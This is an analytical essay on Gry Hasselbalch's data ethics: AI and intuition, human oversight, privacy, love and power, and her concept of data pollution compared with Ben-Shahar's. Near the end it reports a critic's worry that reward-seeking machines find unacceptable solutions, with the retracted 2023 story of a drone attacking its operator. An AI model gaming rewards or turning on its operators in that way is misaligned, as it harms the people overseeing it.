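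Bergson made a similar distinction between intellect and intuition. The intellect understands movement by dividing it into fixed points, like the frames of a film, while intuition grasps it as it happens, in what Bergson called duration, meaning time as people live through it. Someone listening to a melody, for example, hears the earlier notes as still present in the later ones. Hasselbalch concludes that AI has intelligence but no intuition. The notes to her March 2026 interview on the podcast The Only Constant describe AI as brilliant at capturing the intellect but "fundamentally incapable" of intuition.

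### Capability and responsibility

The first premise is true, and perhaps applies more widely than Hasselbalch allows. She told Leffler that machines that make decisions for us apply a kind of utilitarian ethics, for example by giving a liver to the patient who will benefit most. But a hospital could equally program the system to favour whoever has waited longest. A better objection is that a program may apply either rule to a patient it doesn't suit, whereas a doctor might notice the poor fit.

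The second premise is plausible for responsibility and doubt, since we would hesitate to call someone ethical if they never reconsidered their decisions or answered for them. It is more controversial for intuition. Leffler suggested to Hasselbalch that a utilitarian would reject an appeal to intuition, and she answered that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already provides a shared basis. This shows that people can agree on norms without agreeing about intuition, which weakens the case for requiring intuition.

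The third premise combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is about capability, that machines cannot doubt or use intuition, and the second is about responsibility, that they cannot answer for what they do.

The book supports the capability claim by citing predictions neural networks made from big data in 2019, which the events of 2020 proved wrong. This is weak evidence even for that claim. The example shows that forecasts from past data fail when the world changes abruptly, but most people did not foresee the events of 2020 either, despite having the intuition that Bergson describes.

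AI's record since then makes the claim harder to defend. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that settled mathematical problems open for decades. Mathematicians often credit such discoveries to intuition. A follower of Bergson could reply that mathematics belongs to the intellect, so the proofs are not evidence about intuition in his sense. That reply is consistent, but then failed forecasts are not evidence about it either, and it becomes unclear what could count for or against the claim.

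Doubt raises a similar problem. Koval reports Hasselbalch's view that AI works with probabilities and, unlike a person, does not hesitate. But a probability already expresses doubt, and a system can refer uncertain cases to a person. The doubt Hasselbalch seems to have in mind also depends on responsibility, because it is the discomfort of someone who knows that the decision is theirs and might be wrong.

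The proofs do not affect the responsibility claim, because a system can solve a famous problem without being able to answer for a mistake. Koval illustrates this difference with scientific authorship. In May 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advised against listing chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Koval notes that some publishers accept manuscripts with a neural network among the authors, but readers still have to turn to people to answer for any errors.

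Hasselbalch bases the responsibility claim on Bergson's view of humans as capable of heroism and of a creative "vital impulse", which will not persuade anyone who rejects his metaphysics. Legal liability does not settle the matter, since companies are liable without being human, and Koval notes that Hasselbalch does not rule out legal liability for AI. It would be enough to argue, more modestly, that people harmed by a decision need someone who can explain it, make amends and change the practice. This would remain a good reason to hold people responsible even if AI became better than humans at every task.

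The conclusion follows only in a limited form. A hospital can take responsibility for automated blood tests without having a doctor repeat each one. Responsibility therefore requires someone to be able to review and reverse important decisions, but it doesn't require a person to make all of them.

### The limits of human oversight

Even in this limited form, the conclusion relies on people overseeing AI well, and Hasselbalch admits that they often will not. According to Koval, she describes two limits. Overseers bring their own education, moral convictions and cultural habits to the task. Even if an organisation could correct for these, the machine would still influence the person deciding. Article 14 of the AI Act calls this danger automation bias and aims to keep overseers aware of it.

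Hasselbalch introduces her thesis with a case from 2020, when police in Detroit arrested a man outside his house for a crime he had not committed because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to the offender. The officers involved could have doubted the match, but people do not always use their capacity for doubt. Hasselbalch suggests that they give it up because they want to avoid hard decisions, knowing they have made some of them badly. In her view, this self-criticism is why humans should keep making such decisions. But it is also a reason to want help, and a person who has decided badly before may decide better with a machine's advice.

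It is also hard to say which human should answer for a decision. Koval's candidates include users, owners, developers and the people who selected or labelled the training data. In an interview with Leffler, Hasselbalch pointed to a proposed EU law on liability for AI, which the Commission later withdrew. Without a clear answer, each person involved can blame another, and the principle that only humans are responsible protects nobody.

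### Privacy as a culture

Hasselbalch thinks rules alone cannot keep people critical, and that data ethics must therefore become a culture, "lived and practiced as a way of being in the world". The book's main example is privacy. If privacy is only a legal right or a moral obligation, people in power can suspend it when they have a pressing reason, usually security. Koval connects this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people argued for limiting privacy to protect public health. Hasselbalch recalls in *Inspiring women in AI* that during the pandemic organisations adopted flawed AI systems, including systems to decide who would get a respirator, without time for proper ethical assessments.

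If privacy is a way of life, governments will find it harder to suspend. People who are used to controlling their data will notice a new form of surveillance and resist it, whatever the law says at the time. Hasselbalch therefore wants people to see human rights less as protection from threats and more as something that expands what they can do within data systems. She regretted that by 2020 Europe had written data ethics into many strategies and guidelines but had not made it a way of life.

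The argument explains well why the law needs public support, but it has two difficulties. The first is that a culture can be indifferent to privacy. Koval's own research with a colleague found that users of smart speakers worry little about privacy, even though they understand that the device may collect and pass on personal information. This indifference gives companies and governments little reason to spend money on protection. Hasselbalch would answer that this has to change, but the second difficulty is that she doesn't explain how to change the habits of people who are content with them.

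Hasselbalch is also too strict. As Koval reads it, the human approach does not let people set aside an ethical norm because of circumstances, and Hasselbalch told Leffler that we should not compromise privacy for other purposes. But the human rights law she relies on allows compromises. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states limit privacy by law when this is necessary in a democratic society, including to protect health. A better lesson from the pandemic would be that limits on privacy need a legal basis, an end date and someone to check them.

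### Love as a counterweight to power

The most unusual part of the human approach is its appeal to love. Stanusch reported that Hasselbalch compared love with power at the book's launch. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman had described power as liquid because it no longer stays within fixed institutions. Hasselbalch said that love is liquid too, and that "love is unconditional". She seems to mean that unconditional love is not tied to one group's interests, so it can challenge power wherever it is exercised.

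The law professor Frank Pasquale, who spoke at the launch, welcomed this as more than "just critique". He contrasted a "tech approach" with the human approach on three points. People who take the tech approach see no fundamental difference between humans and machines, reject a global baseline for regulating AI, and regard talk of ethics as an obstacle. Those who take the human approach insist on the difference, believe that people everywhere share some fundamental values, and treat ethics as the intellectual foundation of regulation. The tech approach describes a familiar kind of technology executive, but a person can hold one of these views without the others. Someone could think that the human mind is a kind of machine and still want strict global rules, perhaps because they expect machines to become very powerful.

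Nathalie Smuha focused on the change from "human-centric" to "human". She said the book's approach "is not about humans, but it is human", and that without it we would dehumanise ourselves. Her reading deserves some weight because she had coordinated the AI HLEG. She is also a sympathetic reader, and later edited the handbook in which Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe (2025) published *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*. Her most useful point was that a biased facial recognition system harms the person it misidentifies, the group that suffers from the bias, and society as a whole, because every citizen then lives under an unjust system that may one day discriminate against them. An approach that considers only the individual would miss the last two harms.

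Koval finds it somewhat naive to expect people not to seek benefits from big data or a share of power for themselves, although she respects Hasselbalch's faith in human responsibility. She also finds Bergson's selfless love somewhat utopian. Still, she thinks the contrast between static and dynamic morality explains why machines can follow encoded norms but cannot live by a morality.

The charge of naivety is only partly fair, since most of the book is about conflicting interests, but it is right about motives. A company that profits from surveillance has no reason to adopt unconditional love, and a citizen cannot take it to court for failing to. Bergson's theory suggests a reply. He thought dynamic morality inspires new norms, which static morality then preserves. So love could explain why people demand a law, but they would still need the law.

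Hasselbalch's best example of this is in her essay *Make Love not War* (2025), which describes the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947 and 1948 as "loving diplomacy". She quotes Eleanor Roosevelt's memory of the drafters arguing over tea about Confucius and Thomas Aquinas. The drafters did try to understand one another across cultures, but they also represented governments, and eight states abstained when the United Nations voted on the text. The drafting looks at least as much like one of Hasselbalch's own spaces of negotiation as an act of love.

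### The closing proposals

The book ends with more practical proposals. As Koval lists them, Hasselbalch wants:

- a new data culture, in which big data and AI help people make ethical decisions
- technologies that strengthen people's critical abilities
- systematic education about sociotechnical systems
- changes in the law to secure human control at every stage of development and use
- critical research on data that takes account of cultural context
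- "ethical governors", drawn from civil society, to assess conflicts of value.

The proposals on education and law are the most useful, because they address the limits of oversight that Hasselbalch acknowledges. Someone who understands how a risk score works is more likely to question it, and a law can give them the authority to overrule it.

The case for ethical governors is more doubtful. Hasselbalch trusts civil society because she thinks that, unlike states and companies, it can look after human interests without pursuing its own. But campaigning organisations have funders, rivals and causes of their own, and some child advocates sided with US technology companies on the GDPR. Voters cannot remove the head of a think tank, and the people it claims to represent may never have heard of it. If data ethics is a form of power, as Hasselbalch says, ethical governors would hold that power too.

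The book, as Koval presents it, does not say who would hold civil society groups to account. One solution would be to let these groups investigate and publish their findings while courts and regulators make the binding decisions. The groups would also have to disclose their funding, and people affected by an assessment would need a way to contest it. This would give civil society less power than Hasselbalch seems to want, but it would be easier to defend.

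### Human power

In *Human Power*, Hasselbalch (2025) examines what "human" means in the human approach. She names seven traits as the foundation of a humanist technology politics: creativity, intuition, feeling and emotion, defiance, love and compassion, lust and life, and wisdom. She wants this politics to protect "humanity as such" as well as the rights and well-being of individuals, and to produce systems that enhance human power rather than replace it. This continues her reply to the charge of individualism in *Data Ethics of Power*, though here she discusses humanity more than other forms of life.

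Her idea of power has also become broader. In the 2021 book, power is mostly something that data systems distribute among groups. In *Make Love not War*, she calls human power double-edged because it includes both brutality and the ability to create change together. She follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who defined power as people acting collectively and distinguished it from strength or domination. Arendt's idea adds that people can create power by organising, even if they own no data. This helps the theory, which otherwise leaves ordinary users dependent on others to share power with them.

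Hasselbalch has also become more concerned with thought and language. In *Inspiring women in AI*, she warns that companies build language models mainly for the most widely spoken languages and may leave smaller ones behind. She has also co-signed the Cannes Declaration on the sovereignty of human thought. Her podcast interview discusses the declaration in terms of how the law could protect the mind from algorithmic manipulation.

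*Human Power* relies more heavily on the capability claim, which is its weakness. Hasselbalch describes the seven traits as unique qualities that machines cannot replicate, but the mathematical results of 2026 already make this hard to defend for creativity. Readers who accept human control of AI because machines lack creativity may stop supporting that control when a machine seems creative.

Her warning about de-skilling does not have this problem. She advises people to decide in advance which tasks they will keep for themselves, because someone who lets AI do all their writing loses practice, even if the AI writes better than they do. The warning also applies to oversight, since a doctor who no longer makes diagnoses will eventually be unable to tell when the machine's diagnosis is wrong.

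## Data pollution and the scholarly reception of the work

The human approach makes people responsible for life in general, and therefore for the energy, water and minerals that data systems consume. Hasselbalch has developed this side of her thinking mostly under the name of data pollution, her term for the linked harms that handling data does to nature, society and individuals.

### From the book to the Bonn initiative

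The 2021 book makes the comparison with environmental politics that led to the concept of data pollution. Koval reports that Hasselbalch thinks data ethics is developing much as environmental politics did. People first argued in public about values, and those arguments produced the idea of sustainable development, which then influenced policy, law and eventually production and research. But no chapter of the book is about data pollution, and Koval's long review does not mention it as one of the book's concepts. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe's 2025 handbook chapter cites the book for BDSTIs and AISTIs but cites a 2022 white paper for data pollution.

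The white paper came out of the Data Pollution & Power initiative, which Hasselbalch led at the University of Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab, founded by Aimee van Wynsberghe. The initiative was due to run from June 2021 to May 2022 and was already under way when the book appeared. Its members worked in fields including healthcare, fashion and political science.

Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe explain their reasons in DataEthics.eu's *Data Pollution & Power*. Hasselbalch says the wish to tackle something as concrete as pollution led to environmental law, a transformed car industry and green technology, and she wants a similar movement for data. Van Wynsberghe distinguishes AI *for* sustainability, such as software that predicts natural disasters, from the sustainability *of* AI, and complains that people promote the first and know little about the second. She also thinks consumers should not bear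 the whole responsibility. In her view, governments should make companies measure the emissions from training and using AI, and may later have to cap them.

### The eight domains

In *New White Paper*, the version of the white paper's conclusion published by DataEthics.eu, Hasselbalch calls data pollution "the unsustainable handling and distribution of data resources". She describes it as an environmental problem with connected effects on our natural, social and personal environments, and traces it through eight domains.

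| Domain | What data pollution is in this domain |
|---|---|
| Nature | A carbon footprint, which is hard to measure |
| Science and innovation | Part of a culture that imagines big data as an unlimited resource |
| Democracy | An imbalance of information between citizens, the state and other powerful actors |
| Human rights | A corrosion of the international human rights system |
| Infrastructure | A concentration of power over data |
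| Decision-making | A bias in human decisions, which creates or reinforces discrimination |
| Global opportunities | Colonialism |
| Time | A "disempowering rationalisation of time" |

The infrastructure domain relies on a comparison with air pollution, which harms people more when the pollutants are concentrated. For example, if one company runs a town's email, maps and payments, a single leak or misuse can do more damage than if ten companies held the same data. Hasselbalch's democracy domain concerns the balances that constitutions protect. Citizens are supposed to know what their government does, but it is not supposed to know how each of them votes.

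Hasselbalch uses "colonialism" to mean that the benefits of big data and AI have gone mostly to the economies of the global North, while the harms are worst for communities that were already the most exposed. This describes a pattern, so it would be clearer to say that data pollution reinforces colonial relations than that it *is* colonialism.

Time is the least obvious domain. Hasselbalch argues that an AI system takes into account only what is useful to it, and that dominant interests decide what is useful. For example, a welfare office's software might record that a woman missed an appointment but have no field for the reason, such as her child being ill. Her past becomes a data point for the office to act on. The argument continues the book's use of Bergson's idea of duration.

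As the table shows, Hasselbalch's definition is weak because it uses "data pollution" sometimes for a practice (the bad handling of data), sometimes for a condition (concentrated power) and sometimes for a harm (discrimination). With ordinary pollution, we can usually tell the factory, the smoke and the lung disease apart, and environmental law depends on our being able to do so.

Hasselbalch says that a movement against data pollution already exists and includes the MyData community, which promotes people's control over their own data. She also notes that companies such as Apple use an ethical stance on data to stand out from competitors. But she thinks many corporate initiatives ignore "historical data pollution" and the advantages it gave them. A company that collected data carelessly for fifteen years and then adopts a strict policy still has the models, customers and market position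 it gained in those years, which a list of principles for future conduct would not address.

### Ben-Shahar's environmental law for data

Hasselbalch did not invent the phrase "data pollution". The security expert Bruce Schneier called data "the pollution problem of the information age" in 2006, and the legal scholar Dennis Hirsch and Jonathan King later argued that businesses could manage privacy violations and data spills with the methods they already used for environmental damage. The phrase also has a different, technical sense, in which the data itself is polluted. Mori, Francey and Mettler report in *Data pollution* that a philosopher used it in 1986 for the distortions that enter data when people work with it, and that engineers still use it for data that is wrong, incomplete or deliberately corrupted.

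Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the most developed account of data pollution before Hasselbalch's. In *Data Pollution* (2018), a draft of his 2019 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, he argues that lawyers have focused too much on privacy. Privacy law deals with harm to the person whose data a company holds. But when Facebook's data helped political groups target voters, he says, the main harm was to the electoral system and everyone who had to live with the result, including people who had never used Facebook. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and pollution is the standard example.

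Ben-Shahar uses this idea to explain the "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about data collection but give away their data in exchange for free services. In his view they are being consistent, because they worry much more about what data collection does to society than about what it does to them personally.

He then argues that the usual legal remedies fail for data as they once failed for smoke. Someone who sues after a leak can rarely prove that this leak caused the harm, just as people with lung disease could rarely trace it to one factory. Contracts do not help either, because the company and the user have no reason to protect third parties. He therefore looks at three tools from environmental law:

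- limits on which data companies may collect, for what purpose and for how long
- a tax on collecting personal data, modelled on a carbon tax
- liability for the full social cost of a data spill, with compulsory insurance.

Limits usually work, but Ben-Shahar warns that they also reduce the benefits of data and stifle innovation. He rejects the popular proposal that companies should pay people for their data, because this only moves money between two parties who produce the pollution together.

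Ronen Avraham, whom Ben-Shahar thanks for comments on the draft, reviewed the paper for Jotwell and found the pollution analogy helpful but imperfect. Unlike smoke, shared data can benefit outsiders, for example when researchers use search queries to predict a flu epidemic. A tax that ignored these benefits would be too high. Environmental regulators also let companies trade pollution permits, which makes sense if it does not matter who emits the carbon. It matters a great deal who holds data, so Avraham suggests "cap-and-don't-trade" to stop a few companies from accumulating everyone's data.

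This last point is close to Hasselbalch's concern, and it shows where the two theories differ. For Ben-Shahar, the problem is that nobody pays the social cost of data. If a tax were set at the right level, a giant platform could pay it and go on collecting, which would be acceptable on the economic argument. Hasselbalch would still object because the platform would keep its power, and might gain more if smaller rivals could not afford the tax. She would also want to know who had decided what the social cost was. Ben-Shahar's concept is also narrower in that it concerns personal data and uses carbon only as a comparison. But a legislator could begin drafting from his article, while the white paper's conclusion mainly calls for awareness, coordination and a movement.

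### What the Cambridge chapter adds

In *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe are more cautious about the term. They call data pollution a "catch-all metaphor" and trace how its meaning widened from privacy to the whole range of harms. They also separate tangible effects from intangible ones. For tangible effects, they cite a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which found that developing one language model, including tuning and experiments, emitted about seven times as much carbon as an average person does in a year. Models have since become far larger, so the figure is useful mainly as proof that people can measure such effects. Intangible effects, such as a loss of privacy or a shift of power, are much harder to measure.

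The chapter mainly adds an analysis of sustainability on the three levels Hasselbalch used in the book. At the design level, a developer in Argentina may want to build a more sustainable system but depend on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, which limits her choices. At the institutional level, a social media company in Silicon Valley has to apply European data protection law to a business model based on collecting data. At the global level, states with different legal systems and political interests negotiate shared rules. The example of the Argentine developer is the best of the three because it shows why telling engineers to behave better may achieve little.

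Van Wynsberghe's influence is clearest in the attention to people whom debates about AI usually leave out. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe mention the miners who extract metals for computers and the communities that live beside large piles of electronic waste. These people may never appear in a dataset, so a theory about who controls data could easily overlook them. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe also point out that "sustainable" can simply mean able to continue, and ask which practices deserve to continue. But they do not offer a method for comparing one harm with another, which we soon need when we apply the concept to particular systems.

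### Two invented cases

Suppose a company uses a data centre that runs entirely on wind power to train software that screens job applicants. The software marks women down because it has learned from the decisions of managers who mostly hired men. If the company advertises this as sustainable AI, Hasselbalch's concept of data pollution provides a good answer to that claim. The system does little damage in the domain of nature but a lot in the domains of decision-making and human rights, and her definition of sustainability covers all three. She warns in the white paper about companies that clean up one domain and go on polluting in another. The concept adds less to the case against the discrimination itself, which is wrong, and in many countries illegal, whatever we call it.

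Hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model together without showing one another their patients' records can use encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it, but this takes far more computing power and therefore more energy. The encryption reduces data pollution in the domain of human rights but increases it in the domain of nature. Hasselbalch's eight domains make this conflict visible, but they don't specify how much extra carbon a given amount of privacy is worth.

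Hasselbalch's broader theory suggests creating a space of negotiation that includes patients and people affected by the energy use. This might produce a fairer decision than leaving it to the hospitals' managers. The participants would still need to know roughly how many tonnes of carbon were at stake and how likely the records were to leak, and they would have to compare two quantities with no common unit.

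Hasselbalch gives little attention to such conflicts in the white paper's conclusion. She reports that supporters of decentralised data storage, which gives people more control, also call it "greener". This is not obviously true, because large data centres can be very efficient. Mori and colleagues cite International Energy Agency figures showing that the work done by data centres grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20% to 70%. Replacing them with many small servers might improve privacy but waste electricity.

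Privacy can also conflict with fairness. DataEthics.eu, in presenting a report from the initiative's website, quotes a warning that developers may train medical AI mainly on patients from countries with weak privacy laws, because their data is easier to get. The resulting tools could then work less well for people in countries with stronger privacy laws. So the initiative knew of at least one case where reducing one kind of data pollution might increase another.

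### One word for carbon, bias and colonialism

A more general objection is that a regulator cannot add up a company's data pollution or set a limit for it. Scientists can measure carbon in tonnes and some kinds of bias by comparing a system's error rates for different groups, but nobody can measure colonialism in either way. Such a broad term may even help companies, since a firm accused of discrimination could point to its solar panels and claim that its data pollution had fallen overall.

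In *Facing the Data Pollution of our Time with a Unified Movement*, Hasselbalch, van Wynsberghe and Yardimci-Geyikci reply in effect that the harms belong together because unequal power lies behind them. They present data pollution as a metaphor to help people see the data economy "at the root of" many kinds of damage. The main problem, they argue, is that the countries and companies with the most computing power also define the problems, choose the solutions and decide how fast to introduce them. Often, the communities that suffer most have no part in these decisions.

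This argument is persuasive about who suffers and why the harm continues. If the people beside a waste dump had a say in how companies design and replace servers, the dump would probably be smaller. The argument is less persuasive about why the harms exist at all. If a thousand universities each had their own data centre and shared power over data equally, they might well emit more carbon than a few large companies do now, so a fair distribution of power could make one form of data pollution worse.

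Mori and colleagues propose a different common cause, the enormous growth in data. In their model, more data lets companies offer better products, which attract more customers, who produce still more data. This growth requires more hardware and energy and concentrates the market, so unequal power is one of its results. Their explanation accounts for carbon emissions better than Hasselbalch's does, but it is weaker on discrimination, because a hiring model trained on a few hundred old applications can be as biased as one trained on millions. Neither explanation probably identifies a single cause of everything on the list.

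The concept does not need a common measure, however. Environmental law uses the word "pollution" for sewage, soot and noise, which have different causes and units, but the word is useful because one factory may produce all three and an inspector should look at them together. "Data pollution" could be useful in the same way if a law required a single assessment of a large AI system, with a separate measure, or at least a separate judgment, for each kind of harm. A company with a wind-powered data centre could not then use its low emissions to offset its treatment of women. Mori and colleagues found that EU law deals with parts of the problem, such as the energy performance of data centres and the protection of personal data, but has no provision for data pollution itself. They want a coordinated approach too, which suggests that the idea has some appeal to researchers who do not share Hasselbalch's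 theory of power.

### Reviews, endorsements and scholarly use

The published reactions to *Data Ethics of Power* are mostly favourable, but many come from people with some connection to the author or the publisher. On its page for the book, Edward Elgar quotes four endorsements, which publishers choose to help sell a book. Frank Pasquale, who later spoke at the launch, calls it "an instant classic of technology law and policy", and van Wynsberghe, who was already working with Hasselbalch in Bonn, calls it "required reading". John C. Havens, a writer on AI ethics, praises the idea of unconditional love. The most informative endorsement is from the philosopher Evan Selinger, who says that critics often dismiss the ethics of technology as a wish list, too far removed from real struggles over power, and that Hasselbalch corrects this. This fairly describes the book's aim, but an endorsement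 is too short to test whether she succeeds.

The launch was not an independent assessment either. John Cabot University organised it with Hasselbalch's think tank, and both discussants, Pasquale and Smuha, were sympathetic to the book.

The same publisher's page reproduces a review from *CHOICE*, an American magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy. The reviewer, K. J. Whitehair, rates the book "Highly recommended" for undergraduates and praises Hasselbalch for going beyond description to examine how power and data ethics affect each other. Whitehair also finds the comparison between the EU and other regions useful for students outside the EU. The review is independent, but it is only one paragraph long, raises no objections, and is very little help in judging whether the theory is right.

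Hasselbalch's examiners presumably looked at the argument more closely, but they assessed the thesis, which came before the book. DataEthics.eu names them as the Danish professor Klaus Bruhn Jensen, the Dutch law professor Simone van der Hof and Safiya Umoja Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, a well-known book on racism in search engines.

Koval is therefore the most substantial independent critic. Besides the objections about governance and love, she questions Hasselbalch's view that developers should spend less effort on writing rules for machines and more on creating surroundings in which people can check and correct what machines do. She argues that a machine trained to seek rewards may find solutions that no sensible person would accept. Her evidence is a US Air Force officer's 2023 story about a drone that attacked its own operator. The officer later said that this was a thought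 experiment and no such test had taken place, so the example doesn't support her, although the general worry about rewards is serious.

Koval also applies the framework outside Europe, to "Data Economy", a national project that the Russian government announced in 2023. She notices that the plans stressed Russian servers, cloud platforms and neural networks but not the rights of citizens, and she asks what ordinary users would gain apart from new services and whether they would have any say. The book's questions about interests and negotiation proved useful in a country whose politics and data laws are very different from the EU's. This supports the framework as a way of finding questions, but leaves open whether Hasselbalch's European answers would suit Russia.

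Other scholars have borrowed single concepts. Calzati and van Loenen make the fullest use of one, building their "data republic" around data interests. Mori and colleagues cite the white paper only in passing, as one of several sources for the comparison between data and oil and for the wider meaning of data pollution. They do not use its eight domains, and they make power a smaller part of their model. The 2025 Cambridge chapter uses the whole framework, but Hasselbalch co-wrote it.

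The work seems to have received little independent assessment, and that assessment deals mainly with the theory. Koval tests the book's arguments with examples and counterexamples, and Mori and colleagues offer a rival account of data pollution. Neither study follows an organisation that tried to use Hasselbalch's framework, so neither shows whether anyone gained power as a result.
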